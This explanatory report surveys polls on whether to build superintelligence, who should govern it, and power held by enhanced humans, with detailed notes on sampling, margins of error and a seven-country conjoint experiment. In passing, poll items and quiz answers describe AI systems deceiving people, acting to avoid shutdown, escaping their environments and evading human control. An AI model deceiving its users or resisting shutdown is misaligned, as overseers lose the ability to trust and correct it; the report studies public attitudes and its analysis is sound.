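# Public opinion on governing superintelligence and on power held by enhanced humans

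## What the surveys ask about: superintelligence, enhanced humans and power

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Human enhancement means using drugs, implants, gene editing or similar means to raise a healthy person's abilities, rather than to restore a lost one. Either could give a great deal of power to people or systems that don't hold it now, and researchers have surveyed the public about that. Polls on advanced AI are recent and plentiful. Surveys on enhancement mostly cover whether people should be allowed to use it. Very few cover whether enhanced people should govern others, so the evidence on that point is mostly indirect.

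### The terms

Pollsters define superintelligence differently, and the definition determines which systems respondents are judging. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, respondents read that "Superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". A system would qualify if it could plan a military campaign better than any general staff, make discoveries that no laboratory could make, and design its own successor. A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not qualify, because it can only play chess.

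The same respondents also read about "Expert-level AI", which matches skilled human experts, for instance by diagnosing illness as well as specialist doctors do. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) asked 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. That is a much lower bar, because a machine could meet it and still be outperformed by every good lawyer and every good engineer. A shift in support between the 2018 and 2025 surveys could therefore reflect a change in opinion or only the difference in the technology described.

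The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives the standard definition of enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Growth hormone injections, for example, are treatment for a patient with a diagnosed deficiency but enhancement for someone with normal hormone levels. So no technology is inherently an enhancement technology, and the developers of even the strangest ones can nearly always point to some medical use. Vaccines are a borderline case, because they can raise a healthy body's resistance above its normal level, yet most people count them as medicine. An enhanced human is a person whose abilities have been raised in this way, even if they are not extraordinary. A healthy cyclist who has had ankle-strengthening surgery to win races is one example.

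A post-human is a being descended or developed from humans whose abilities lie far outside the present human range, such as an uploaded mind, which is a person's mind running as software. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) counts a being as post-human if it has at least one capacity, for healthy life, thought or emotion, that greatly exceeds what any living person could reach without new technology. He imagines someone who feels stronger than ever at 170 and talks with friends in a language for thoughts that unaugmented people cannot have. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed fit to 200 would also count, though voters would presumably find that person less alarming than a mind able to outwit lawmakers. Bostrom lists inequality and conflict between humans and post-humans among the objections to his view, but sets them aside because his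 subject is whether such a life would be good to live. He therefore leaves open whether post-humans should have authority over anyone else.

### AI in December 2026

No AI system yet meets the definition of superintelligence, though in parts of mathematics AI now does what the best people could not. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable arguments, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Progress elsewhere is fast but uneven. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference,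 the running of trained models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. AI still has weak judgment, and METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

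This pace affects how to read even a recent poll. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 poll read a list of superhuman abilities that included solving mathematical problems humans had struggled with for centuries. About thirteen months later, a mathematician and an AI model had solved one that was nearly 170 years old.

### Four questions that polls run together

The surveys cover four questions. The first is whether anyone should build superintelligence, and the second is who should govern it, such as companies, national regulators or an international body. The third is whether AI should itself make political decisions, such as setting a budget or choosing which asylum claims to accept. The fourth is whether enhanced people should hold power over others.

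People can answer these questions in almost any combination. Someone might want superintelligence built as soon as possible under a strict regulator, but oppose giving it any role in making laws. Another person might dread superintelligence and still prefer a simple algorithm to the local council for allocating school places. Someone can also think adults should be free to take a memory drug and still object to a government made up of people who take it.

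Bryson Gillette asked the first two questions separately, with one item on how developers should proceed and another on who should determine whether and how they do. The firm also had respondents rate possible reasons for and against development, and some of these reasons mix the subjects. For example, 65% called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. They were rating an argument about building the technology, and the firm did not ask which decisions they would hand over or on what terms, so the result doesn't show that the public rejects AI in government. Similarly, 53% rated "expanding human capabilities and consciousness" a good reason to develop it, but this doesn't show what they think of enhanced people or of such people holding office.

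### Transition plans

A transition plan is a proposal for how societies should get from today's AI and institutions to a world with superintelligence, including who decides at each step. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched a very short one, a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. According to the text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the ban should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable,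 and "strong public buy-in". The signatories did not specify what would count as strong. It could be a steady majority in polls, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and these might well give different results.

Companies trying to build such systems also appeal to public consent. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "must be democratically governed", and that whether to proceed with AI that rapidly improves itself must depend partly on informed democratic choices. Supporters of a ban and a leading developer both rest part of their case on what the public will accept, which surveys can begin to measure.

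People who propose these plans also have a practical reason to look at the data, because a ban or a licensing system has to pass through legislatures and then survive several elections. Zhang and Dafoe expected the public to become more influential in AI policy over time, as it already was in immigration, trade and climate policy. How far that happens depends partly on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote or contact politicians, whichever side they take.

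The Future of Life Institute takes a side in this debate and also publishes evidence on it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), its summary of the Bryson Gillette poll, came out in the same month as the statement. The institute's position is a reason to read the poll's questions closely, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

### How the surveys work

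*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents see. Almost none were about artificial general intelligence. The review ended in March 2025, before the Bryson Gillette poll, so that gap has since narrowed.

The first thing to check in any poll is how the pollster recruited the respondents. For a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list that covers most of the population, usually home addresses or telephone numbers. Many pollsters use this method to recruit a panel, a group of people who answer surveys regularly, mostly online. Pew Research Center (2023) points out that the researchers then know the chance of selecting each address but not the chance that the person living there will agree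 to join. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers whom a company has recruited by whatever means are convenient. Both kinds of survey usually take place online, so the word "online" in a methods note doesn't show which kind it was. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* bases the finding in its title on 29,937 interviews from summer 2021, in which three panels of each kind answered the same questionnaire.

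Pollsters then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Suppose women are half of all adults but only 40% of a sample. Each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. If 70% of the women and 50% of the men favor a ban on superintelligence, support is 58% before weighting and 60% after. Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. If the older people who join web panels are fonder of technology than other people their age, giving them extra weight won't remove that bias and may increase it.

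The margin of error describes how far a result is likely to stray because the pollster interviewed a sample instead of everyone. At the usual 95% level, and for a simple random sample, it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of respondents. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and pollsters normally report that value. For 1,000 respondents it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. For 2,000 it is about 2.2. Doubling the sample therefore buys less than one point, and halving the margin takes four times as many people. In 95 surveys out of 100, the true figure should lie within the margin on either side of the result.

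Subgroups have wider margins of error, as the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) explains. About 15% of Bryson Gillette's sample, or some 300 people, scored low on a quiz about what AI can already do, and the formula gives this group a margin of 5.7 points. Comparisons between polls are also less certain. The margin on the difference between two separate polls of 1,000 people is about 4.4 points, so a move from 50% to 54% may not reflect a real change in opinion.

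Weighting usually widens the margin of error further, and careful pollsters include this in the figure they report. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) at Elon University gave ±3.5 points for a weighted probability sample of 1,005 adults, where the plain formula gives 3.1. Its 1,005 interviews were about as informative as 784 from a simple random sample. Bryson Gillette's ±2.2 matches the plain formula for 2,000 people, with no visible allowance for weighting, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The calculation has no firm basis for opt-in samples, because nobody knows anyone's chance of selection. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR's view that reporting a sampling margin for such a sample is "misleading". Even a perfect sample doesn't prevent errors from badly worded questions or from non-attitudes, which are answers made up on the spot by people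 who had no view before the interview.

The form of the question also affects the results. Agree-disagree questions, which offer one statement to accept or reject, tend to inflate agreement. When Zhang and Dafoe asked whether AI and robots "require careful management", 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. Hardly anyone objects to the general idea, but this result is little help to a legislator, since a supporter of a ban and a supporter of light safety testing could both agree. Multiple-option questions show how opinion is spread across rival courses of action. Bryson Gillette's options ranged from never developing the technology, through developing it only after confirming that it can be controlled, to developing it as quickly as possible. Grouping the answers afterwards can hide differences, however. The firm's "not bought in" group combines people who want superhuman AI never built with people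 who would build it once it was safe, and those positions call for quite different laws.

Experiments can show what changes people's opinions. Zhang and Dafoe ran a simple one by randomly assigning respondents to versions of their question that mentioned AI, robots or both. The wording made no detectable difference. In a vignette experiment, each respondent judges a short description of a case, with some details varied at random. Suppose 1,000 people read about a candidate for mayor, and half of them read that the candidate has a brain implant that improves memory. If 55% would vote for the candidate without the implant and 43% for the one with it, the gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Because respondents were assigned a version at random, the implant is the likely cause. This reasoning also applies to opt-in volunteers, though the size of the effect may differ in the wider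 population.

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between options built from several randomly varied features. The options might be two plans for advanced AI that differ in who approves new systems, how long a pause lasts and whether voters get a referendum. For each feature, researchers calculate a marginal mean, which is the share of times people choose an option with that feature, averaged over the other features. When respondents must choose one of two options, 50% is neutral. If plans with a referendum won 58% of the time and plans with a two-year pause won 51%, the referendum made plans more popular and the pause hardly mattered. Conjoint experiments are the best of these tools for studying trade-offs, which any transition plan involves. But a respondent who detests both plans still has to pick one, so the winning plan may be one that most people would vote down.

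## National polls on whether to build superintelligence

Polls in the United States and Britain have found that very few people want superintelligence built as fast as possible. The share who want it stopped depends heavily on what other answers the poll offers. When the only choices are yes and no, about six in ten oppose building it. In the most detailed poll, which also let people accept superintelligence once it was safe, three in ten said it should never be built.

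### The Future of Life Institute poll of 2025

Bryson Gillette ran that poll with the Future of Life Institute from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The firm reached the 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel. It asked them to judge "Expert-level AI", which matches skilled human experts and pursues complex goals on its own, and "Superhuman AI", which goes well beyond the best human experts. Before judging superhuman AI, respondents read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and that critics warn of "extreme risks".

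Respondents then chose how developers should proceed with each technology.

| How to proceed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40% | 34% |
| Positions in between, which the firm called "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12% | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

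The 34%, 12% and 11% come from subtracting one published share from another, so rounding could put them off by a point. The first two rows make up the group that the firm called "not bought in", which was 57% for expert-level AI and 64% for superhuman AI. Although this group is only 7 points larger for superhuman AI, the share who want the technology never built is nearly twice as large, and the share who would wait for proof of safety is smaller. The prospect of a much more capable system therefore seems to move some people from a conditional objection to a permanent one.

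The 16% of respondents who were content with superhuman AI under current conditions were an unusual group. Two-thirds were men, 22% worked in tech, and 42% used AI tools every day. These percentages are rough because the group included only about 320 people.

Most respondents accepted scientific progress as a good reason to build superhuman AI, and most accepted human extinction as a reason not to. Solving all major scientific challenges was rated a good reason to build it by 67%, and creating abundance and eliminating scarcity by 66%. Support was lower for competing with other countries (59%), ending disease, aging and death (58%), and space exploration (56%). Among the reasons against, human extinction and AI becoming impossible to control each drew 66%, the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology 65%, and systems improving beyond human intervention 64%. At least about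 a third of the sample must therefore have accepted both scientific progress as a reason to build superhuman AI and extinction as a reason not to. For expert-level AI, more respondents accepted curing diseases (83%) and wider access to education and healthcare (75%) as benefits than accepted any of the risks, none of which drew more than 64%.

About 23% of respondents called human extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably think extinction is too unlikely to count. But the scale ran from "very good" to "very bad", so hurried respondents could easily have picked "bad" to say that extinction would be bad. If so, the poll understates how many people take the risks of superhuman AI seriously.

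The Future of Life Institute emphasized that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. On the firm's quiz about current AI abilities, 72% of high scorers were "not bought in" on superhuman AI, against 49% of low scorers, a gap well outside the margin of error. However, the correct answers included AI's ability to deceive people and to take actions to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knew those facts scored higher and also had more reason to worry, so the choice of questions partly produced the gap. People's ratings of their own knowledge show the opposite pattern. Among those content with superhuman AI under current conditions, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, while 55% of the "not bought in" group claimed none or only a basic understanding.

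The firm also asked respondents to rate several policies separately. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% support and 12% opposition, and regulation like that for pharmaceuticals got similar results. An immediate pause until the technology is proven safe got 64% support, which matches the "not bought in" figure but comes from a different question. Since 73% and 64% add up to 137%, at least 37% of respondents supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Someone could consistently want a pause followed by slow development. The ratings don't show which policy these people would choose if Congress could pass only one.

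Low scorers on the quiz were less consistent. Their two favorite approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. At least some of these respondents were probably approving whatever approach the firm showed them, which is a known problem when people rate items one by one.

Two-thirds of respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, while 23% thought something would prevent it. 49% expected it within five years. Since 64% objected to building it under current conditions, at least three in ten both objected and expected it to be developed.

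Respondents most favored international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop the technology, with national regulatory agencies a close second, followed by independent scientific organizations and then the companies building it. Respondents who scored low on the quiz, however, favored the companies most.

### Yes-or-no questions on a ban

In late September 2026 the same firm polled 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. This time the firm defined it as AI that outsmarts people in almost every field, and gave scientific research, strategy and persuasion as examples. The 58% is not an update of the 2025 result, because the question was different. It was about companies,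 so the 58% may include some people who would accept superintelligence from a government laboratory. It may also include people who would drop their objection once someone had shown the system to be safe, which was a separate answer option in 2025.

The same firm also conducted both polls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between polls from different firms would be. If the firm's recruiting or weighting over-represents worried people, both results will be too high by a similar amount.

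A different firm found similar results in Britain. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, reported a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults conducted on January 16 and 17, 2025, for Control AI, a nonprofit focused on AI risks. In the poll, 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, 63% supported prohibiting AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful, and 75% supported prohibiting systems that can escape their environments. The most support, 87%, was for a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

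At least 47% of the British sample backed both the ban on smarter-than-human models and the law requiring proof before release. The ban would stop a company from building such a model. The proof requirement would apply only before release, so a company could still build one and use it privately in its own research. A government that adopted only the proof requirement, the more popular measure, would therefore leave open whether smarter-than-human models should be built.

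Comparable national polls are hard to find outside the United States and Britain, and the largest gap is in Asia. Attitudes in China matter especially because Chinese competition is a common argument in the United States against slowing AI development.

In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced. The bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. It targeted AI that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

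This result is hard to interpret because the question joined two measures. Voters who wanted a two-year pause and then superintelligence under a strict regulator had to accept or reject the whole package, as did voters who wanted only the permanent ban. The 68% is reasonable evidence that the package would be popular when first announced, but not that 68% want superintelligence banned forever. That share is probably much lower, since 30% chose "never" in 2025.

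### Stopping AI or slowing it

Several polls in the same month offered slowing down as an alternative to stopping, and more people chose slowing down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30, gave respondents four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Of the respondents, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated". The other two options drew at most 23% combined.

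The 30% who chose to stop picked a temporary halt, so they differ from the 30% who said "never" in 2025. They are better compared with the whole "not bought in" group, the 64% who wanted superhuman AI built only after its safety was confirmed or not at all. Part of the gap between 30% and 64% must come from the subject of the questions, since "powerful AI systems" is a broader category than superhuman AI and could include next year's chatbots. The option to slow down probably also explains some of the gap, because many people who say "not until it's safe" may be satisfied with slower development and more testing.

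Fear of catastrophe didn't always lead to support for stopping either. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 30% wanted to stop. At least 43% therefore had this concern but chose a milder option or gave no answer. One possible reason is that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone in the larger group might reasonably prioritize controls on users over a ban on more capable systems.

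CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, has the same main finding, that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most respondents also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Other pollsters asked only whether the current pace is right. For *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on September 24-28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, which makes this one of the most dependable samples in this group. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that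 AI stays under human control.

This poll was well sampled, but it was not about superintelligence. Respondents who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of a data center near home, a child's homework or a job in trucking. The result shows that a slowdown would start with broad sympathy, but not what people think should happen at the end of it.

All of these September polls were taken just after AI company leaders had called for a slowdown, while researchers at the same companies were warning in public that their work could kill everyone. News like that can move answers for a few weeks, but there is little sign that it changed opinion on the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% answered "too quickly" in a February survey, seven months earlier. Pew also recorded 16% as not sure, so its question isn't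 close enough to the September one to measure a change, but a large jump would probably have been visible.

Pollsters have also tested support for caution against the best-known argument for speed, competition with China. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. TIME reported that in a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates for "a more cautious path", 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. In the same poll, 50% favored using America's lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. These majorities are large partly because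 respondents could choose "careful" without giving anything up. Even a company racing to build superintelligence could call its approach careful if it had a big safety team.

### Why the alternative matters

The clearest evidence on the gap between a ban and regulation comes from a later poll by the AI Policy Institute. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of its questions to 1,007 likely voters on June 10-11, 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents chose between three policies, two at a time:

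- Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the producers of AI models would face no new rules.
- Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in safety and security measures against extreme risks, including AI that helps create bioweapons or evades human control.
- Under the "ban", building AI systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved that they would be safe.

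Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred guardrails to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. Because the same people answered each question, at least 42% of the sample must have chosen the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. Democrats liked the ban somewhat more than Republicans did, but both parties preferred guardrails to it by more than two to one.

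Advocates of a ban can truthfully cite the 63%, and opponents can cite the 21%. The 63% is more useful if Congress is choosing between a ban and doing nothing, since the public favors the ban in that case. The 21% is more useful if Congress is also considering a serious licensing or testing bill, because most of the ban's support then shifts to that bill.

Earlier, 82% of the same voters had agreed, and 8% had disagreed, that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control over them. That seems inconsistent with only 21% supporting a ban, since both policies would make developers wait for proof. The ban drew less support partly because it would stop every system more powerful than today's, including many far short of superintelligence. The guardrails option also included keeping AI from evading human control, so people could get the protection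 they wanted without a ban. In addition, the 82% comes from an agree-disagree question that offered no alternative and mentioned no drawbacks.

The 66% also warrants caution. Respondents had already answered a series of questions about testing and reviewing AI models before they reached these pairs, which may have made guardrails seem like the normal solution. The description of guardrails also assumed that they would work. But nobody knows how to guarantee that a superintelligent system won't evade human control, and a voter who believed that might see the ban as the only one of the two options that could achieve what the guardrails are meant to achieve.

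Together, the polls suggest a fairly consistent order of preference. Very few people want AI developed at full speed, and few want it unregulated. Around three in ten, on the 2025 figures, want superintelligence never built. Most of the rest want conditions on it, and they will accept either a halt or a slowdown depending on which the pollster offers. Results differ on how strong people want those conditions to be.

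### How headlines merge the answers

The apparent message of these polls can reverse depending on which answers are added together. In the 2025 results for superhuman AI, 64% were against building it now, counting those who answered "never" and those who answered "only after confirming it's safe". But 66% didn't rule out building it, counting the "only after confirming it's safe" group, the "ambiguous" group and the people happy with current conditions. Both totals are correct because both include the 34% who would wait for proof of safety. These respondents would side with supporters of a permanent ban now but oppose them once there was a convincing safety case.

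In the highlights of its summary, the Future of Life Institute accurately reports that 64% think superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe or should never be developed. Further down, though, the figure appears between the words about waiting for scientific agreement on safety and the words "or should never be developed at all". A quick reader could conclude that 64% would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, which is almost twice the real number. The institute also describes the 5% who want development "as quickly as possible" as the only support for the status quo, though the 11% who chose normal business processes were arguably endorsing it too.

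*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), the summary of the June poll, uses two names for the same policy. It calls the policy "a temporary ban" when reporting that voters preferred it to no regulation, and "an outright ban" when reporting that they preferred guardrails. Voters read almost the same description of the policy in both comparisons. A reader of the summary could easily think that voters rejected a permanent ban, but the ban they rejected would end once research proved the systems safe.

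Perrigo's article on the British poll has also carried two titles, one about Britons wanting to ban smarter-than-human AI and the other about Britons wanting stricter rules than their government does. The title about a ban is based on the 60% figure and describes people who want no such system at all. The title about stricter rules describes nearly everyone in the poll, including people who only want a safety test before release.

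### Whether opinion is changing

None of these pollsters has asked about building superintelligence twice in the same words, so the polls don't provide a trend. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, an earlier YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute found 63% of voters in favor of regulation that would actively prevent it. The 2025 poll gave 64% and the September 2026 poll gave 58%. The 6-point drop between the last two is larger than sampling error would usually produce. But the respondents changed from all adults to registered voters, the definition changed, and the 2025 figure combined two answers from a longer list. Any of these differences could account for the drop even if nobody had changed their mind.

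Pollsters have repeated some questions about AI in general. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls this an 11% increase, but it is an increase of 11 percentage points, or 25%. The share was 53% in September 2026, so the rise seems to have happened before that month's warnings from inside the AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

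Answers to a broader question changed much less. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, a change that sampling error alone could explain. Americans may have become more specific about the harms they expect without becoming much more worried overall. Neither series measures whether opinion on building superintelligence has moved toward "never" or toward "not yet".

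## Who the public wants to govern advanced AI

Most people who would accept superintelligence want conditions on it, which someone would have to set and enforce. The best evidence on whom the public would choose comes from an experiment about AI in general. In most of the seven countries it covered, people cared a good deal about the purpose of AI rules and much less about who writes them. Polls show that Americans distrust AI companies and distrust their own government nearly as much, but still want it to regulate AI.

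### The seven-country experiment

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people per country from its online panels, using quotas for age, gender and education.

Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two possible values:

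- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- The authors of the rules were either government authorities or technology firms.
- The rules applied at either the national or the international level.

Respondents compared proposals in pairs. For example, they might compare international safety rules written by governments with national innovation rules written by technology firms. They chose one proposal from each pair, then rated both from 1 to 7. Each respondent judged three pairs on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare, and together they judged 256,302 proposals. Before each set, they read a short text on benefits and risks. The warfare text mentioned battlefield advantage, but also arms races and human responsibility.

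Proposals aimed at safety won 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. One proposal won in every pair, and the proposals were split evenly between the two purposes, so the two win rates must average 50%. Safety proposals therefore won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%.

These percentages understate the preference in head-to-head choices. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so safety could neither gain nor lose. Removing those pairs gives safety's share of the direct contests:

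$$\frac{0.5625 - 0.43 \times 0.5}{0.57} \approx 0.61$$

When respondents had to choose between safety and innovation, they chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%.

The other two gaps were much smaller. Government rules beat rules written by firms by 2.9 percentage points, and international rules beat national ones by the same amount, so each preferred option won about 51% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg added up the effects of the separate features to estimate how whole proposals would do. International safety rules written by governments would win 59% of the time, and national innovation rules written by firms 41%. Safety rules would do better even with the less popular author and level, with national safety rules written by firms winning 53% of the time and international innovation rules written by governments 47%.

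The ratings varied less than the choices. The best combination averaged about 4.8 on the 7-point scale and the worst about 4.5, both above the neutral point of 4. Few of these proposals would provoke much resistance on their own.

The smaller gaps call for caution. Respondents chose the first-listed proposal 55.8% of the time regardless of its content, so position mattered about four times as much as who would write the rules. Position can't explain the results, because each feature appeared equally often in both places, but its effect suggests that many choices were casual. The preference for government over firms also grew during the survey. Compared with the first set of pairs, it was 4.0 points larger in the second and 2.9 points larger in the third. The overall gap was 2.9 points, so the gap in the first set must have been less than one point. Either respondents needed practice to take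 in who would write the rules, or they were forming their opinion as they went. The preference for safety didn't change in this way.

About 39% of the sample also failed a strict attention check, which told people halfway through a question about news sources to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably weakened the results rather than creating them.

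### Where the countries differ

The pooled figures hide large differences between countries. The table gives each gap in rounded percentage points. A minus sign means respondents preferred the opposite option, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
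| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |

Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and the other five publics preferred international rules. This is a problem for hopes that public pressure will produce a treaty, since China and the United States are the two countries whose agreement matters most. Lundgren and Tallberg link the pattern to research on trade and the environment, where people's views follow their country's competitive position. Some respondents in China may also have been reluctant to choose against their government's authority, even in a confidential survey.

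People can prefer national rules and still support international ones. On the same additive figures, international safety rules written by governments would still win about 54% of the time in China, because respondents' preference for rules written by governments outweighs their dislike of international ones. In the United States, they would win 60% of the time. A treaty negotiated by governments fits Chinese opinion better than any arrangement designed by technology firms, even a purely national one.

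Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to private bodies where the state is less equipped to handle complex technology. In Brazil and South Africa, the preference for firms appeared only for AI in the workplace, where companies are the main users.

Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three choices, but social position made more. Respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job gave safety 8.5 points less weight, and government authority 8.6 points more, than people with none of these advantages. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, AI policymakers, who mostly come from the advantaged group, may underestimate how much everyone else cares about safety.

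Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which they describe as innovation-led, market-led and national, is the furthest from what citizens want, including Americans. Their evidence is strong on safety, where the American gap is 17 points, but weak on the other two features, because Americans preferred government-written rules by only 3 points and were indifferent between national and international rules.

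### How far this carries over to superintelligence

None of the proposals concerned superintelligence. The introductory texts described call centers and warehouses, facial recognition, and attack drones. Respondents also couldn't choose to stop a technology or leave it unregulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how many would have wanted either.

The preference for safety seems the result most likely to carry over to superintelligence. It was nearly the same for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7), and it was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or its consequences as unpredictable. Most people who hear a description of superintelligence find it at least that worrying.

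Answers about who should write the rules, and at what level, depended more on the subject. Respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms for the workplace, but preferred governments by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare. The preference for international rules was 5.0 points for warfare and about 2 points elsewhere. If people see superintelligence as something another country could use against them, warfare is the closest comparison, and support for international rules might be higher than the pooled figure. But they may also want their own country to have such a weapon, which could lower that support. For warfare, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules.

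A person who wants the government to regulate facial recognition may also be horrified by the idea of a government owning a superintelligent system. The experiment measured views on regulators with fairly ordinary power, and a body that could control superintelligence would have much more.

### Whom Americans trust

The experiment offered only governments and technology firms as options, and a poll with a longer list produced a different favorite. In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and the AI industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies got 21%, as did an international organization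 "such as one run by the United Nations". Another 17% trusted none of the options.

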